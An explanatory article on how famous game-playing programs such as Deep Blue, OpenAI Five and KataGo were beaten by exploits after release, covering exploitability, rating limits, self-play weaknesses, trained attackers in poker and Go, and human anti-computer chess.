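# How Famous Game-Playing AIs Were Beaten After Release, and What This Shows About Testing for Generality

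## How game-playing programs are built and tested before release

Researchers have long used game-playing programs to measure progress in artificial intelligence, and several of these programs have beaten the best human players. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II in matches announced in January 2019. In April of that year, OpenAI Five defeated Team OG, the reigning world champions of the team video game Dota 2. KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, plays far above the level of any human.

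Some of these programs then lost to much weaker players. OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five for a few days, and teams well below champion level found strategies that beat it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur one level below the top amateur rank (Vice, *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*), won 14 of 15 games against KataGo (PC Gamer, *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*). The research company FAR AI had trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, and Pelrine carried out that program's method by hand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) took the defeats of OpenAI Five as a sign that such programs lack generality, the ability to handle tasks unlike any they have encountered.

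### The four games

Chess players must calculate exact sequences of moves and judge the positions that result. They can see the whole board and have about 35 legal moves to choose from each turn. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory and capture enemy groups. They have about 250 possible moves each turn, and the fate of a group can depend on stones far away.

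In Dota 2, two teams of five compete on a map that is mostly hidden from view. Each player controls one "hero", a character with its own abilities, and the team must coordinate for about 45 minutes to destroy a structure in the enemy base. In StarCraft II, a single player must run an economy, build an army, scout an opponent who is mostly out of sight and direct the fighting, all in real time. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the game to rock-paper-scissors, because no single strategy is best against all the others.

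### Search with a hand-written evaluation

A classical chess engine combines a search through possible continuations with a human-written formula that gives any position a numerical score. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical values for the formula. A pawn counts 100 points, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The programmer then adds or subtracts points for factors such as king safety and piece mobility.

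The search makes up for the crudeness of the formula. Write e₀(p) for the formula's score of position p, seen from the side whose turn it is. Looking d moves ahead gives the score

e_d(p) = max over p′ of −e_{d−1}(p′),

where p′ runs over the positions one move away. The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, whose gain is the player's loss. Suppose a queen can take a defended pawn. A search one move deep scores the capture at +100. A search two moves deep includes the recapture of the queen, scores the line at around −800, and the engine plays something else. Engines save a great deal of time by dropping lines that cannot change the final choice, a technique with the name alpha-beta search. In typical chess positions, Regan estimates, good use of these cutoffs reduces the 30 to 40 moves at each step to an effective 6 or so.

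Deep Blue took this design about as far as the hardware of the 1990s allowed. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match, and an evaluation with over 8,000 features. Such a machine is weak at judging anything that its evaluation formula omits or that happens beyond the depth of its search. An earlier machine from the same project, Deep Thought 2, had evaluation hardware that could not recognise "bishops of opposite color", a feature that makes a draw much more likely in the endgame. The team added the feature in software, but this slowed the machine and caused new errors where the software and hardware interacted.

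Today's engines still use search but have replaced the formula. Stockfish, the leading free engine, dropped the last of its hand-written evaluation in version 16.1 and now scores positions with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that are set by training on examples. Its developers describe Stockfish 18, released in 2026, as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

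### Self-play

Hand-written evaluation never worked well for Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes this to the subtlety of the game. Nobody found good enough rules of thumb, so programs had to learn to judge positions from data. That data can come from human games or from self-play, in which a program learns from games against current or past copies of itself.

KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), learned entirely from games against itself. Its neural network has two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, the program runs a search that follows the more promising continuations further. The number of positions it examines is its number of "visits". Training then adjusts the first output towards the moves that came out best in the search,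 and the second towards the result of the game. The improved network plays the next round of games, and the cycle repeats over millions of positions. Because the network evaluates positions much better than a formula does, the search can be far smaller. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose method KataGo follows, examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish at the time.

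OpenAI Five used no search. Its network received the state of the game about seven times a second and output an action each time. It started with random weights and had no human games to copy. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the newest version played itself in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. It received rewards for winning and for intermediate steps such as collecting resources. By OpenAI's count, it played about 45,000 years of the game in ten months. People still wrote parts of the system by hand, including the order in which heroes bought items, and it could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

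AlphaStar started from human games instead. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained a network to imitate human players, then had a league of such networks play one another. Some members of the league, called "exploiters", were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, so that further training could remove those weaknesses. DeepMind thus made the search for exploits part of training, which neither of the other two projects did in this form.

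A program trained by self-play learns about the positions that arise when copies of it play each other, and learns little about the rest. In March 2017, OpenAI's first Dota agent beat other bots but "got confused against humans" (OpenAI, 2018). The developers began to vary the health, speed and starting level of units at random during training, which led to less familiar situations, and the agent began to beat people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that self-play tends to find and remove the easy exploits. Exploits that the copies never try on each other remain. In theory, idealised forms of self-play end in a strategy that nobody can exploit, but no actual training run on a game as large as Go has that guarantee.

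### Tests before release

Pre-release testing means whatever the developer measured before outsiders had access. The easiest test to run is a game against another program, most often an earlier version of the same one. Stockfish's testing system, Fishtest, plays the current engine against a copy with one proposed change, using volunteers' computers. For Stockfish 15, the developers tried nearly 13,000 changes, kept the best 200, and used roughly a billion games in a year. OpenAI rated each new version of OpenAI Five against a fixed pool of reference agents, and found that the April 2019 version won 99.9% of games against the one from the previous summer. Such tests are good at detecting small gains in strength. But the opponents come from the same family as the program and probably share many of its tendencies, so a weakness that none of them can exploit will not show up however many games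 they play. DeepMind tried to widen the range of opponents by adding test agents that followed particular human strategies and were kept out of training.

Human testers bring in other ideas. *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives a dated list of opponents for OpenAI's simpler Dota bot, which played one against one. In May 2017 a tester from the bottom 15% of players reported that he was improving faster than the bot. By early June it beat him, and in July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional. A year later OpenAI Five worked its way up through a team of OpenAI employees, a team from the game's publisher, an amateur team and a semi-professional one. Deep Blue's developers took on the grandmaster Joel Benjamin as a consultant and added features to the evaluation to address problems found in test games against him. Testers like these can play repeatedly and tell the developers what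 they find. When one of them kept beating OpenAI's one-against-one bot, the developers increased the random variation in training until he started to lose. But there are never many such testers, and they mostly test whether the program is good enough yet.

Exhibition matches with professionals sample the highest level of skill in very few games:

| Program | Matches with professionals | Games |
|---|---|---|
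| Deep Blue (1997) | Two warm-up matches by a smaller version, then Kasparov | 4, then 6 |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Three private series, then Team OG | 6, then 2 |
| AlphaStar (announced January 2019) | Dario "TLO" Wünsch, then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz | 5, then 5 |

*OpenAI Finals* (Irpan, 2019) records the three private series, all of which OpenAI Five won 2–0. Builders of chess machines also had few chances to test them against strong humans, and Regan describes how they had to forecast their machines' ratings by other means. A professional who has only two games to play, and has an audience or a reputation at stake, also has little reason to use one of them for an odd experiment. An expert's impression is not a substitute for such experiments. Sumail, the leading one-against-one Dota player, lost 6–0 to OpenAI's bot in August 2017 and called it unbeatable, but visitors at the same tournament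 then found several ways to beat it.

### Exploits and ordinary losses

An exploit is a strategy that beats a system by using a specific weakness, without being better at the game overall. Many losses don't involve exploits. For example, after OpenAI Five retired, its developers trained a second agent from scratch with the final version of their code. The new agent won over 98% of its games against the original, most likely because it was the stronger player.

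Wang and colleagues propose using a third player to check whether an attacker is winning through general strength. If the attacker beats the program, the program beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the attacker, then the attacker cannot be winning through general strength. Their own attacking program passes this test. It beats KataGo at settings far above human level, yet FAR AI's *Human games* includes two games in which Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of the researchers, defeated the attacker by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The researchers also tracked how much computing the attack needed, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a similar program for longer, and they would hesitate to call that an attack.

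Human wins are harder to classify, because people who find exploits are often good players too. The professional Pajkatt won a game against OpenAI's bot in 2017 by buying the magic wand item unusually early. The bot had never faced that purchase in training, so he had found a real gap, but he was also among the best players in the world. Repetition helps settle such cases, because an exploit keeps working and other people can learn it, whereas a lucky win is hard to reproduce.

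A winning trick keeps working especially against a fixed agent, a system that does not learn while others play against it. Wang and colleagues assume such an opponent in their main experiments because developers commonly train a model once and then release it unchanged. A human champion who falls for a trick can study the game overnight, but a fixed agent will be open to the same trick in every later game.

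### Robustness, flexibility and generality

Chollet's criticism is about generalization, which he informally defines as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. He distinguishes several degrees. Robustness is the ability to handle new cases of a known task, given plenty of examples. An image classifier is robust if it can tell cats from dogs in photographs it has never processed. Flexibility is the ability to handle a broad family of related tasks without further help from the system's makers, including in situations they could not have foreseen. His example is a household robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Generality is the ability to handle entirely new tasks across the whole range of human experience, even when they share only abstract features with earlier tasks. He ranks all three above programs that face nothing new, such as one that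 plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible game.

Chollet also distinguishes between situations that are new only to the system and those that are new to its developers as well. If a programmer foresees a problem and writes in the answer, the program gets better at the task, but only because the programmer anticipated it. Chollet therefore wants tests whose tasks are unknown to both the system and its developers.

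"Robustness" has a second meaning in research on attacks. Wang and colleagues use the word for performance in the worst case, against an opponent who is searching for weaknesses. Chollet uses it for performance on new cases drawn from a known distribution, the usual mix of cases. A Go program could be robust in Chollet's sense, handling almost everything that ordinary opponents do, and still lose nearly every game to one particular attacker.

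### Comparing an uneven record

People had different opportunities to find weaknesses in the programs for each of the four games. In chess, they often targeted machines' weaknesses in arranged matches, like those that followed International Master David Levy's 1968 bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The public never got to play Deep Blue, which, according to AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*, IBM retired months after the 1997 match. AlphaStar played ordinary players on StarCraft II's official online ladder, but under an anonymous account, and those games were themselves the evaluation. Vinyals and colleagues state that they "do not directly measure" how open AlphaStar was to exploitation under repeated play. Anyone who registered could play OpenAI Five at Dota 2 for four days, and anyone with a computer can play KataGo at Go indefinitely.

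A win under one set of conditions can therefore mean much more than a win under another, and a failure to find an exploit may only mean that nobody had enough opportunity to look for one. The cases can be compared on five points: what the developers had tested beforehand, who could attack the system, how long they had, whether they could try again, and whether the system learned in the meantime.

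Knowing how a program was tested makes it possible to tell whether an exploit came from a gap in the testing or got past a test that should have caught it. It also matters who has played against the program, because numbers and equipment count as well as skill. Thousands of curious players will try things that three professionals will not, and a researcher with a copy of the program can run another program against it around the clock. Time matters too, because finding an exploit may take a long time. KataGo had been in wide use for about three years, including by professionals, before Wang and colleagues published attacks that, as far as they knew, nobody had used before.

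The last two questions are linked, because a second attempt helps most when the opponent hasn't changed. For the early AlphaStar matches, DeepMind drew agents from a pool without replacement, so a professional who spotted a weakness in one game could not count on facing the same agent in the next. OpenAI's 2017 bot changed from day to day. Pajkatt beat it on a Monday by buying a magic wand early. The developers added that purchase to its training, and on Wednesday the new version beat the professional Arteezy 10–0.

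## What win rates and ratings leave unmeasured

Games against earlier versions, hired testers and professionals measure a program's average-case performance, which is how often it beats the opponents it happens to meet. A program can do very well on this measure and still have terrible worst-case performance, which is its result against the opponent best able to beat it. Game theorists measure worst-case performance by exploitability.

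### Exploitability

The definition applies to two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each such game has a value, the average result a player gets when both sides play perfectly. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and the players swap sides so that neither has an advantage. The value is then 1/2. The exploitability of a strategy π is

exploitability(π) = v − min over σ of u(π, σ),

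where v is the value of the game, u(π, σ) is the average score of π against the opponent σ, and the minimum runs over all possible opponents. A perfect strategy scores at least v against everyone, so its exploitability is zero. When both players use such strategies, neither can gain by changing alone, a situation with the name Nash equilibrium. At the other extreme, a strategy that some opponent beats every time has an exploitability of 1/2, the maximum.

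A program might always lose to one odd style of play and beat everything else. If one opponent in 1,000 uses that style, the program's win rate is 99.9%, but its exploitability is 1/2. A tester who picks 100 opponents at random has a 90% chance of missing the style and recording a perfect score. The win rate would fall to 50% if half of all players started using the style.

Low exploitability doesn't guarantee a high win rate either. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option a third of the time has zero exploitability, but only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes this as a drawback of equilibrium play, which gives up the extra winnings available from weak opponents. Conversely, a developer who selects programs by win rate may choose one that is easy to exploit. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing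 Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can favor brittle programs, which take advantage of those opponents' particular flaws but have serious weaknesses of their own.

### What a rating can represent

An Elo rating is a single number for each player. It goes up when the player scores better than expected and down when the player scores worse. The expected score is

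E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Suppose one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors, and each plays 100 games against each of the others. Everyone wins 100 games and loses 100, so all three get the same rating. The rating formula then predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every pairing, although one of the two always wins. More games would not help, because a single number per player cannot represent a non-transitive cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

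Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. If a second scissors player joins, rock beats two opponents and loses to one, while paper beats one and loses to two. Ratings fitted to these results put rock about 180 points above paper and predict that rock will score about 74% against it, even though rock still loses every game to paper.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that any such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a strength, and the result depends only on the difference between the players' strengths. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. Elo captures only the transitive part. Testers also can't be sure they have found every cycle because, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, a player that appears to be dominated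 may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who had only watched rock play paper would conclude that paper was better.

### Why self-play can leave weaknesses

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is one of the idealised forms of self-play that end in an unexploitable strategy. At each step, the learner works out the best possible reply to the average of everything played so far, then adds that reply to the record. If the average has a weakness, the next reply exploits it, and later replies must account for that reply too. In rock-paper-scissors, the proportions of the three moves in the record approach one third each, which is an equilibrium because the average strategy then has no weakness left.

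In practice, self-play mostly trains a program against its latest version rather than against this long-run average. In rock-paper-scissors, such a learner would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so each version would beat the one before, but the fourth would be no better than the first. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that self-play relies on the assumption that a program that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones, which may not be true when there are cycles. Developers can keep some old versions as opponents, as OpenAI did, but those versions only cover styles that training has already produced.

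The other difficulty is finding the best reply. Fictitious play assumes the learner can find it exactly, but a neural network improves in small steps from what it already does, so it may never try a long, strange plan that brings no benefit until the final move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) suggests that an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration and leave a program stuck.

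Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on two games with many cycles. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divided ten coins among three areas, and the larger pile won each area. With the same training budget, self-play did worse than three methods that trained against a whole population of earlier agents, partly because it produced only one final agent. When the researchers judged every version from the Blotto run as a group, self-play slightly outperformed two of the three methods. So the earlier versions contained useful strategies that the last one lacked, and a developer who releases only the final network loses them.

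### The spinning-top claim

Cycles would matter less if they were rare among strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that they are rare at that level in games people enjoy. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents overall strength and width represents the amount of cycling at that strength. Players of middling strength have many styles that counter one another, so the shape is wide in the middle. It narrows towards the upper tip because few styles work at the highest level, and games between the best players depend mostly on skill. It also narrows at the bottom, where a few strategies lose to almost everything.

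"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the wide middle exists. Suppose each player uses its first moves to spell out an identity number, and both players then look up in a shared table which of them should lose. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a cycle through every identity number. Half a Go board has room for about 1,000 bits of such signalling, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies are absurd ways to play Go, and the proof doesn't extend to strong players.

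The evidence for the narrow tip comes from experiments. For games such as Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board, the researchers created about 1,000 computer players that searched to different depths, including some that tried to lose. They computed an equilibrium mixture for the whole sample, set aside the strategies in it as the top cluster, and repeated the process on the rest. The clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends. In Colonel Blotto, by contrast, the clusters kept growing as strength increased. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the spinning-top shape in data from real games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

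This evidence is weakest for the large games, where exploits matter most. The StarCraft II sample was 900 agents from AlphaStar's training, and Czarnecki and colleagues caution that its shape may reflect how those agents were produced more than the game. The players in the small board games were all variants of two search methods, and none had been trained to attack another.

A strategy that beat one of the strongest players but lost to weak ones would cast doubt on the claim, because it would create a cycle running from near the tip down to the lower levels. Wang and colleagues argue that their attack on KataGo is such a strategy, since it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. If the sample contained only KataGo, the attacker and an amateur, the clustering method would put the amateur in the top cluster with KataGo.

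A defender of the claim could reply that a program with such a weakness was never near the tip. Czarnecki and colleagues allow for this possibility. They cite the exploits people found in OpenAI Five as a sign that training can produce weak strategies, and argue that cycles may affect learning programs more than humans. But if a program can be rated far above every human and still be far from the tip, its rating is no evidence that it is hard to exploit.

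### Measuring the worst case in poker

In a small enough game, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. They fix one player's strategy, then work backwards from every possible ending to find the opponent's best choice at each decision. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, has only 288 distinct situations in which a player must decide. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) repeats the exact calculation throughout training for Leduc and three other small games.

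Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes is far larger, with about 3 × 10^14 decision points, but an exact calculation is still possible. In 2008 the program Polaris defeated professionals at this game. According to course slides from Swarthmore College, a perfect opponent could have won about a quarter of a big bet per game from it.

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, reduced exploitability to almost nothing. Their algorithm plays against itself many times and takes the average of its strategies, much as fictitious play does. They set their target by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, always making the best possible reply. That comes to about 61 million hands. Luck changes the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds (a standard forced bet), so over a lifetime the average is uncertain by about

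1.64 × 5/√61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds per hand.

A strategy that loses less than this to the opponent that best exploits it is practically impossible to tell from a perfect one. Bowling and colleagues confirmed by exact calculation that their strategy met this target.

When players may bet any amount, the number of decision points rises to about 10^160 and exact calculation is impossible. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simple attacker called a local best response. It starts by treating all hands the bot could hold as equally likely. After each bot action, it looks up how likely the bot's strategy was to take that action with each hand, and updates the probabilities. It then estimates the profit from each of its options, assuming that nobody will bet again. For a raise, the estimate includes the chance that the bot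 folds at once. The attacker takes the most profitable option, or folds if none is profitable.

The tested bots included Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in the 2016 computer poker championship. Matches among the top three had all ended with margins below 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. The table gives the attacker's average winnings in the same unit. It also covers a third bot, which distinguished every possible hand but planned for only a few bet sizes.

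| Attacker's options | Slumbot | Act1 | Bot with full card information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything, in the last two rounds | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, in all rounds | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Both championship bots would have lost far less to this attacker by folding every hand. Their close matches with each other had not revealed this weakness. Slumbot had finished ahead of Act1, yet the attacker's best result was against Slumbot.

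The attacker's results depended heavily on its own settings. With 56 bet sizes in every round, it won only 763 from Slumbot because it bet before it had learned much about the bot's cards. Against the third bot, it lost 536 per hand when limited to the bet sizes the bot had planned for, though an exact calculation under the same limits found that a perfect attacker would have won 90. A tester who relied on the attacker's loss alone would have missed this weakness, and a far larger one appeared when the attacker could use other bet sizes.

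### Trained attackers

The local best response depends on rules of thumb for poker. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) replace these rules with learning, so the same method works for other games. Playing against a fixed program is an ordinary single-player problem, and its best solution is a best response. Their attacker learns by playing the fixed program and uses the program's strategy to predict its replies during search. They call the result an approximate best response.

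They first tried the method on opponents whose exploitability was known or easy to estimate. Against players who moved at random, it achieved at least 95% of the possible score in most games. In no-limit poker, it won 47.9 big blinds per hand from a bot that mixed calls and raises regardless of its cards, compared with 24.4 for the best local-best-response result. They then tried it on much stronger programs. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of Go games against a version of AlphaZero that used no search, and 65% when AlphaZero examined 800 positions per move.

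Any attacker, however good, gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because exploitability is defined by the opponent that would do best against the program, and a given attacker may not be that opponent. If the attacker wins 97% of games where perfect play would give 50%, the program's exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. A 3% win rate could mean that the program is nearly perfect or that the attacker was trained badly.

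Recent work still has this limit. *NashPG* (2025) calculates exact exploitability for two small poker games and trains a new attacker against each version of its program in larger ones. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three attackers with different methods and reports the most successful, which can only bring the bound closer to the true figure. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains attackers against Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version, their average reward fell from about 1.0 per round against an early Solly to about 0.25 against later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the reward could also have fallen because its remaining weaknesses were harder for this type of attacker to find.

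Wang and colleagues assume that every Go program has weaknesses, because the game is too large for any computer to play perfectly. The effort needed to find a weakness is therefore a more useful measure than whether one exists. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much computing it takes to train a successful attacker, and testing whether the program can overcome the attack by searching longer during the game. They also check for game-losing blunders that a human would not make.

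## Chess: human play aimed at the weaknesses of programs

Anti-computer chess means playing for positions that a program handles badly, even when the same moves would be pointless or weak against a person. Strong players practised it from the 1970s until about 2008. Researchers can calculate a best response to a program in small poker games but not in chess, so the evidence consists of match scores and the players' accounts of their methods.

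By about 1990, grandmasters were studying programs' games much as they would study a human rival's. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists the weaknesses the grandmasters found. Programs played badly in closed positions, in quiet positions that required no action, and in many endgames. They would accept lasting damage to their position to win a pawn, and they overvalued trapped pieces. Many of these weaknesses arose because the programs searched only a certain number of moves ahead.

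### The horizon effect

A chess program scores a move using only the positions within its search depth. If a move merely delays a loss beyond that depth, the program scores it as though it had prevented the loss. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, described this error as the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), contains the classic example.

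In the example, the program plays White and searches three plies deep, where a ply is one move by one side. After the third ply it also follows any captures, so that it doesn't stop partway through an exchange. A black pawn on b5 attacks the white bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black traps it by advancing another pawn from c5 to c4. A human player can tell at once that the bishop is lost. The program's search finds this too, because the retreat, the pawn advance and one more white move make three plies, and the captures that follow include the loss of the bishop, worth about 300 points.

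The program then examines a different first move, a pawn push from e4 to e5 that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and comes out about even. Black does better to capture the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop to b3. That again makes three plies. Black can still trap the bishop by advancing the c-pawn, but the program does not consider this move because it isn't a capture. The line appears to save the bishop while losing only a pawn, worth about 100 points, so the program plays it.

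On the next turn the bishop is still under attack. The program finds that it can give up a rook for a black bishop, a loss of about 200 points, and again delay the capture of its own bishop beyond the depth of its search. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, until a winning position became hopeless.

People could also provoke the error on purpose. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Friedel (2020) describes a trick he used in 1983 against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer, at one of its lower settings. Capturing a trapped black knight with his king would have lost the game, because Black's king would have had time to help its pawns. He moved his king away instead. The computer could have won by bringing its king forward, but its search showed White coming back for the knight. It gave up a pawn, which delayed the capture beyond the end of the search,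 and two moves later gave up another, which was enough for a draw. This is an unusually clear case of an exploit because Friedel's king move would have been useless against a person.

Programmers had already tried searching the most promising line two plies further, which uncovered the simplest delaying moves. Berliner argued that the extra depth would not be enough, because a threat that took longer to carry out would still fall outside the search.

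### Closed positions and slow plans

In a closed position, the two sides' pawns block each other and few captures are possible. The players move their pieces behind the pawns until one of them is ready to open a line. This preparation can take ten moves (20 plies) or more, but an eight-ply search covers only four moves by each side. With about six moves to examine at each ply, going from 8 plies to 20 would multiply the work by 6¹², or about two billion.

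When a program can't search to the end of a plan, it has to choose between moves with almost the same score, and small terms in its evaluation formula decide. Berliner describes an endgame in which White can win by walking the king around the side of the board to attack Black's pawns. The programs of the time would have moved the king to the most central square, because the formula gave points for that, and then had to move it away on the next turn. If opening a line for a rook would bring an advantage, a program also tended to open it at once, instead of preparing first as human players learn to do, because the advantage counted only if it appeared within the search.

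In 1991 the Australian master Darryl Johansen used this weakness against Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. He knew programs handled closed positions badly, so on his seventh move he closed the centre with a pawn advance that his pieces were not well placed to support. Black's only active plan was to push a pawn on the other side of the board, but Deep Thought made waiting moves while Johansen built up an attack. He won in 37 moves.

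### David Levy's matches

David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, made the best-known bet on computer chess at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. Accounts differ on who bet against him. Levy explained in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that people joined at different times and nobody wrote anything down. The artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy had just lost a game to Levy and predicted that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary, and McCarthy and his colleague Donald Michie took half each. Seymour Papert later added £250, as did the programmer Ed Kozdrowicki, who never paid. Michie then doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250.

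The deciding match was in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, the strongest opponent of the ten-year period. Levy checked each move for tactical tricks a few moves deep, and otherwise made moves whose purpose would only become clear much later. He took this too far in the first game and barely escaped with a draw, then won the next two. In the fourth game he played sharply as an experiment, and lost. He went back to his slow method, won the fifth game and took the match 3½–1½.

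Levy estimated that the program was at least 200 rating points weaker than he was. That difference predicts a score of at least 76%, and he scored 70%, so his greater playing strength is enough to explain his success. The contrast between the fourth game and the others suggests that his style also mattered, but the evidence for this is a single loss.

In 1984 Levy beat Cray Blitz, the reigning computer world champion. He remembered the score as 4–0, possibly with one game forfeited because of a hardware fault. His training partner Danny Kopec had helped him develop what Levy called a "do-nothing" strategy, in which he waited for the program to weaken its own position. Kopec helped him again in December 1989, when Levy played Deep Thought in London and lost 4–0, as he had predicted. Levy reached a very good position in the first game but could not compete once the program's calculation came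 into play.

### The Aegon and Harvard Cup tournaments

From 1986 to 1997, the Aegon tournaments in The Hague matched equal numbers of people and programs, with every game between a person and a program. The early human teams were local players, some of whom specialised in beating computers, and a few International Masters. They won 53–43 in 1988. Grandmasters joined from 1989, but the programs improved faster. The programs first finished ahead in 1993, by 98½ to 93½, then tied in 1994 and won the last three tournaments. Müller and Schaeffer caution that the line-ups changed too much to compare the years properly.

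The Harvard Cup in the United States matched programs against grandmasters only, and gave each player 25 minutes per game. The humans won every time, but their share of the points fell from 84% in 1989, when the programs included Deep Thought, to 75% in 1991, when only microcomputers took part. It was 61% in 1994 and 65% in 1995. So anti-computer methods did not stop the programs from catching up, even though the grandmasters had more experience with them each year.

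David Bronstein, who had played for the world championship in 1951, was the most successful specialist at Aegon. He scored 11½ points out of 12 across the 1992 and 1993 tournaments, when he was in his late sixties. While other players tried to keep positions dull and closed, Bronstein preferred complicated ones in which he gave up a pawn or so and attacked the king. He reasoned that the extra pawn would make the program overrate its position. In 1993 the program Hitech captured one of his pawns with a rook that then had no way out. Material was level, but the rook was of little use, and Bronstein won.

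Other common methods worked less well. Many players made odd opening moves to take a program out of its opening book, a stored set of prepared moves. This seems to have backfired for Bronstein in 1990, when he lost to Hitech in 24 moves. The grandmaster Alexander Shabalov also lost when he tried it against WChess in 1994, using an old opening that brings the queen out early. Leaving the book forces the program to calculate, which is what it does best, and the odd moves may give the person a worse position. Another standard piece of advice was to simplify to an endgame. Susan Polgar, soon to be women's world champion, did this against MChess Pro in 1995, and the program outplayed her there.

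Closed positions were safer for human players. John van der Wiel beat the program Hiarcs at Aegon in 1995 by keeping the game closed and waiting for a chance to break through. A chess column in The Independent that year likewise advised readers to keep the position closed, manoeuvre patiently and avoid tactics.

### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov had long known that chess programs would take material they should have left alone. Kasparov (2010) recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. He was getting into trouble in one game, but escaped with a sacrifice that the machine wrongly accepted. In his first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, he lost the opening game, studied the machine's play, then won three of the remaining five games and drew two.

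Deep Blue was much improved when it played Kasparov again in May 1997. IBM had kept its preparations secret, and its consultant Joel Benjamin had worked on the machine full-time since August 1996, looking for weaknesses. Benjamin was one of the most successful anti-computer players and had not lost a Harvard Cup game to a computer before the 1995 event. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team told AI Business that the added chess knowledge kept Kasparov from using "the same tricks he used in 1996".

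*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes how the games went. Kasparov won the first after giving up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn, a kind of exchange that programs usually misjudged. He chose a closed opening in the second, but this time Deep Blue played very well. At one point it was about to win material, but after searching for some 15 minutes it found that Kasparov would get good play in return, and it made a quieter bishop move instead. Kasparov later resigned in a position where he could have forced a draw by repeated checks. Deep Blue had mistakenly allowed the draw because the drawing line ran slightly beyond its search horizon, but Kasparov missed the line too.

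The next three games were draws, although Kasparov had good positions in all of them. In the sixth, he made a well-known opening mistake on move seven and lost in 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat think he mixed up the order of two moves. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he played the move on purpose because he believed that it was not in Deep Blue's opening book and that the machine would not make the knight sacrifice that punishes it. Deep Blue made the sacrifice. If this explanation is right, Kasparov lost the match 3½–2½ after a failed attempt to exploit the program in the deciding game.

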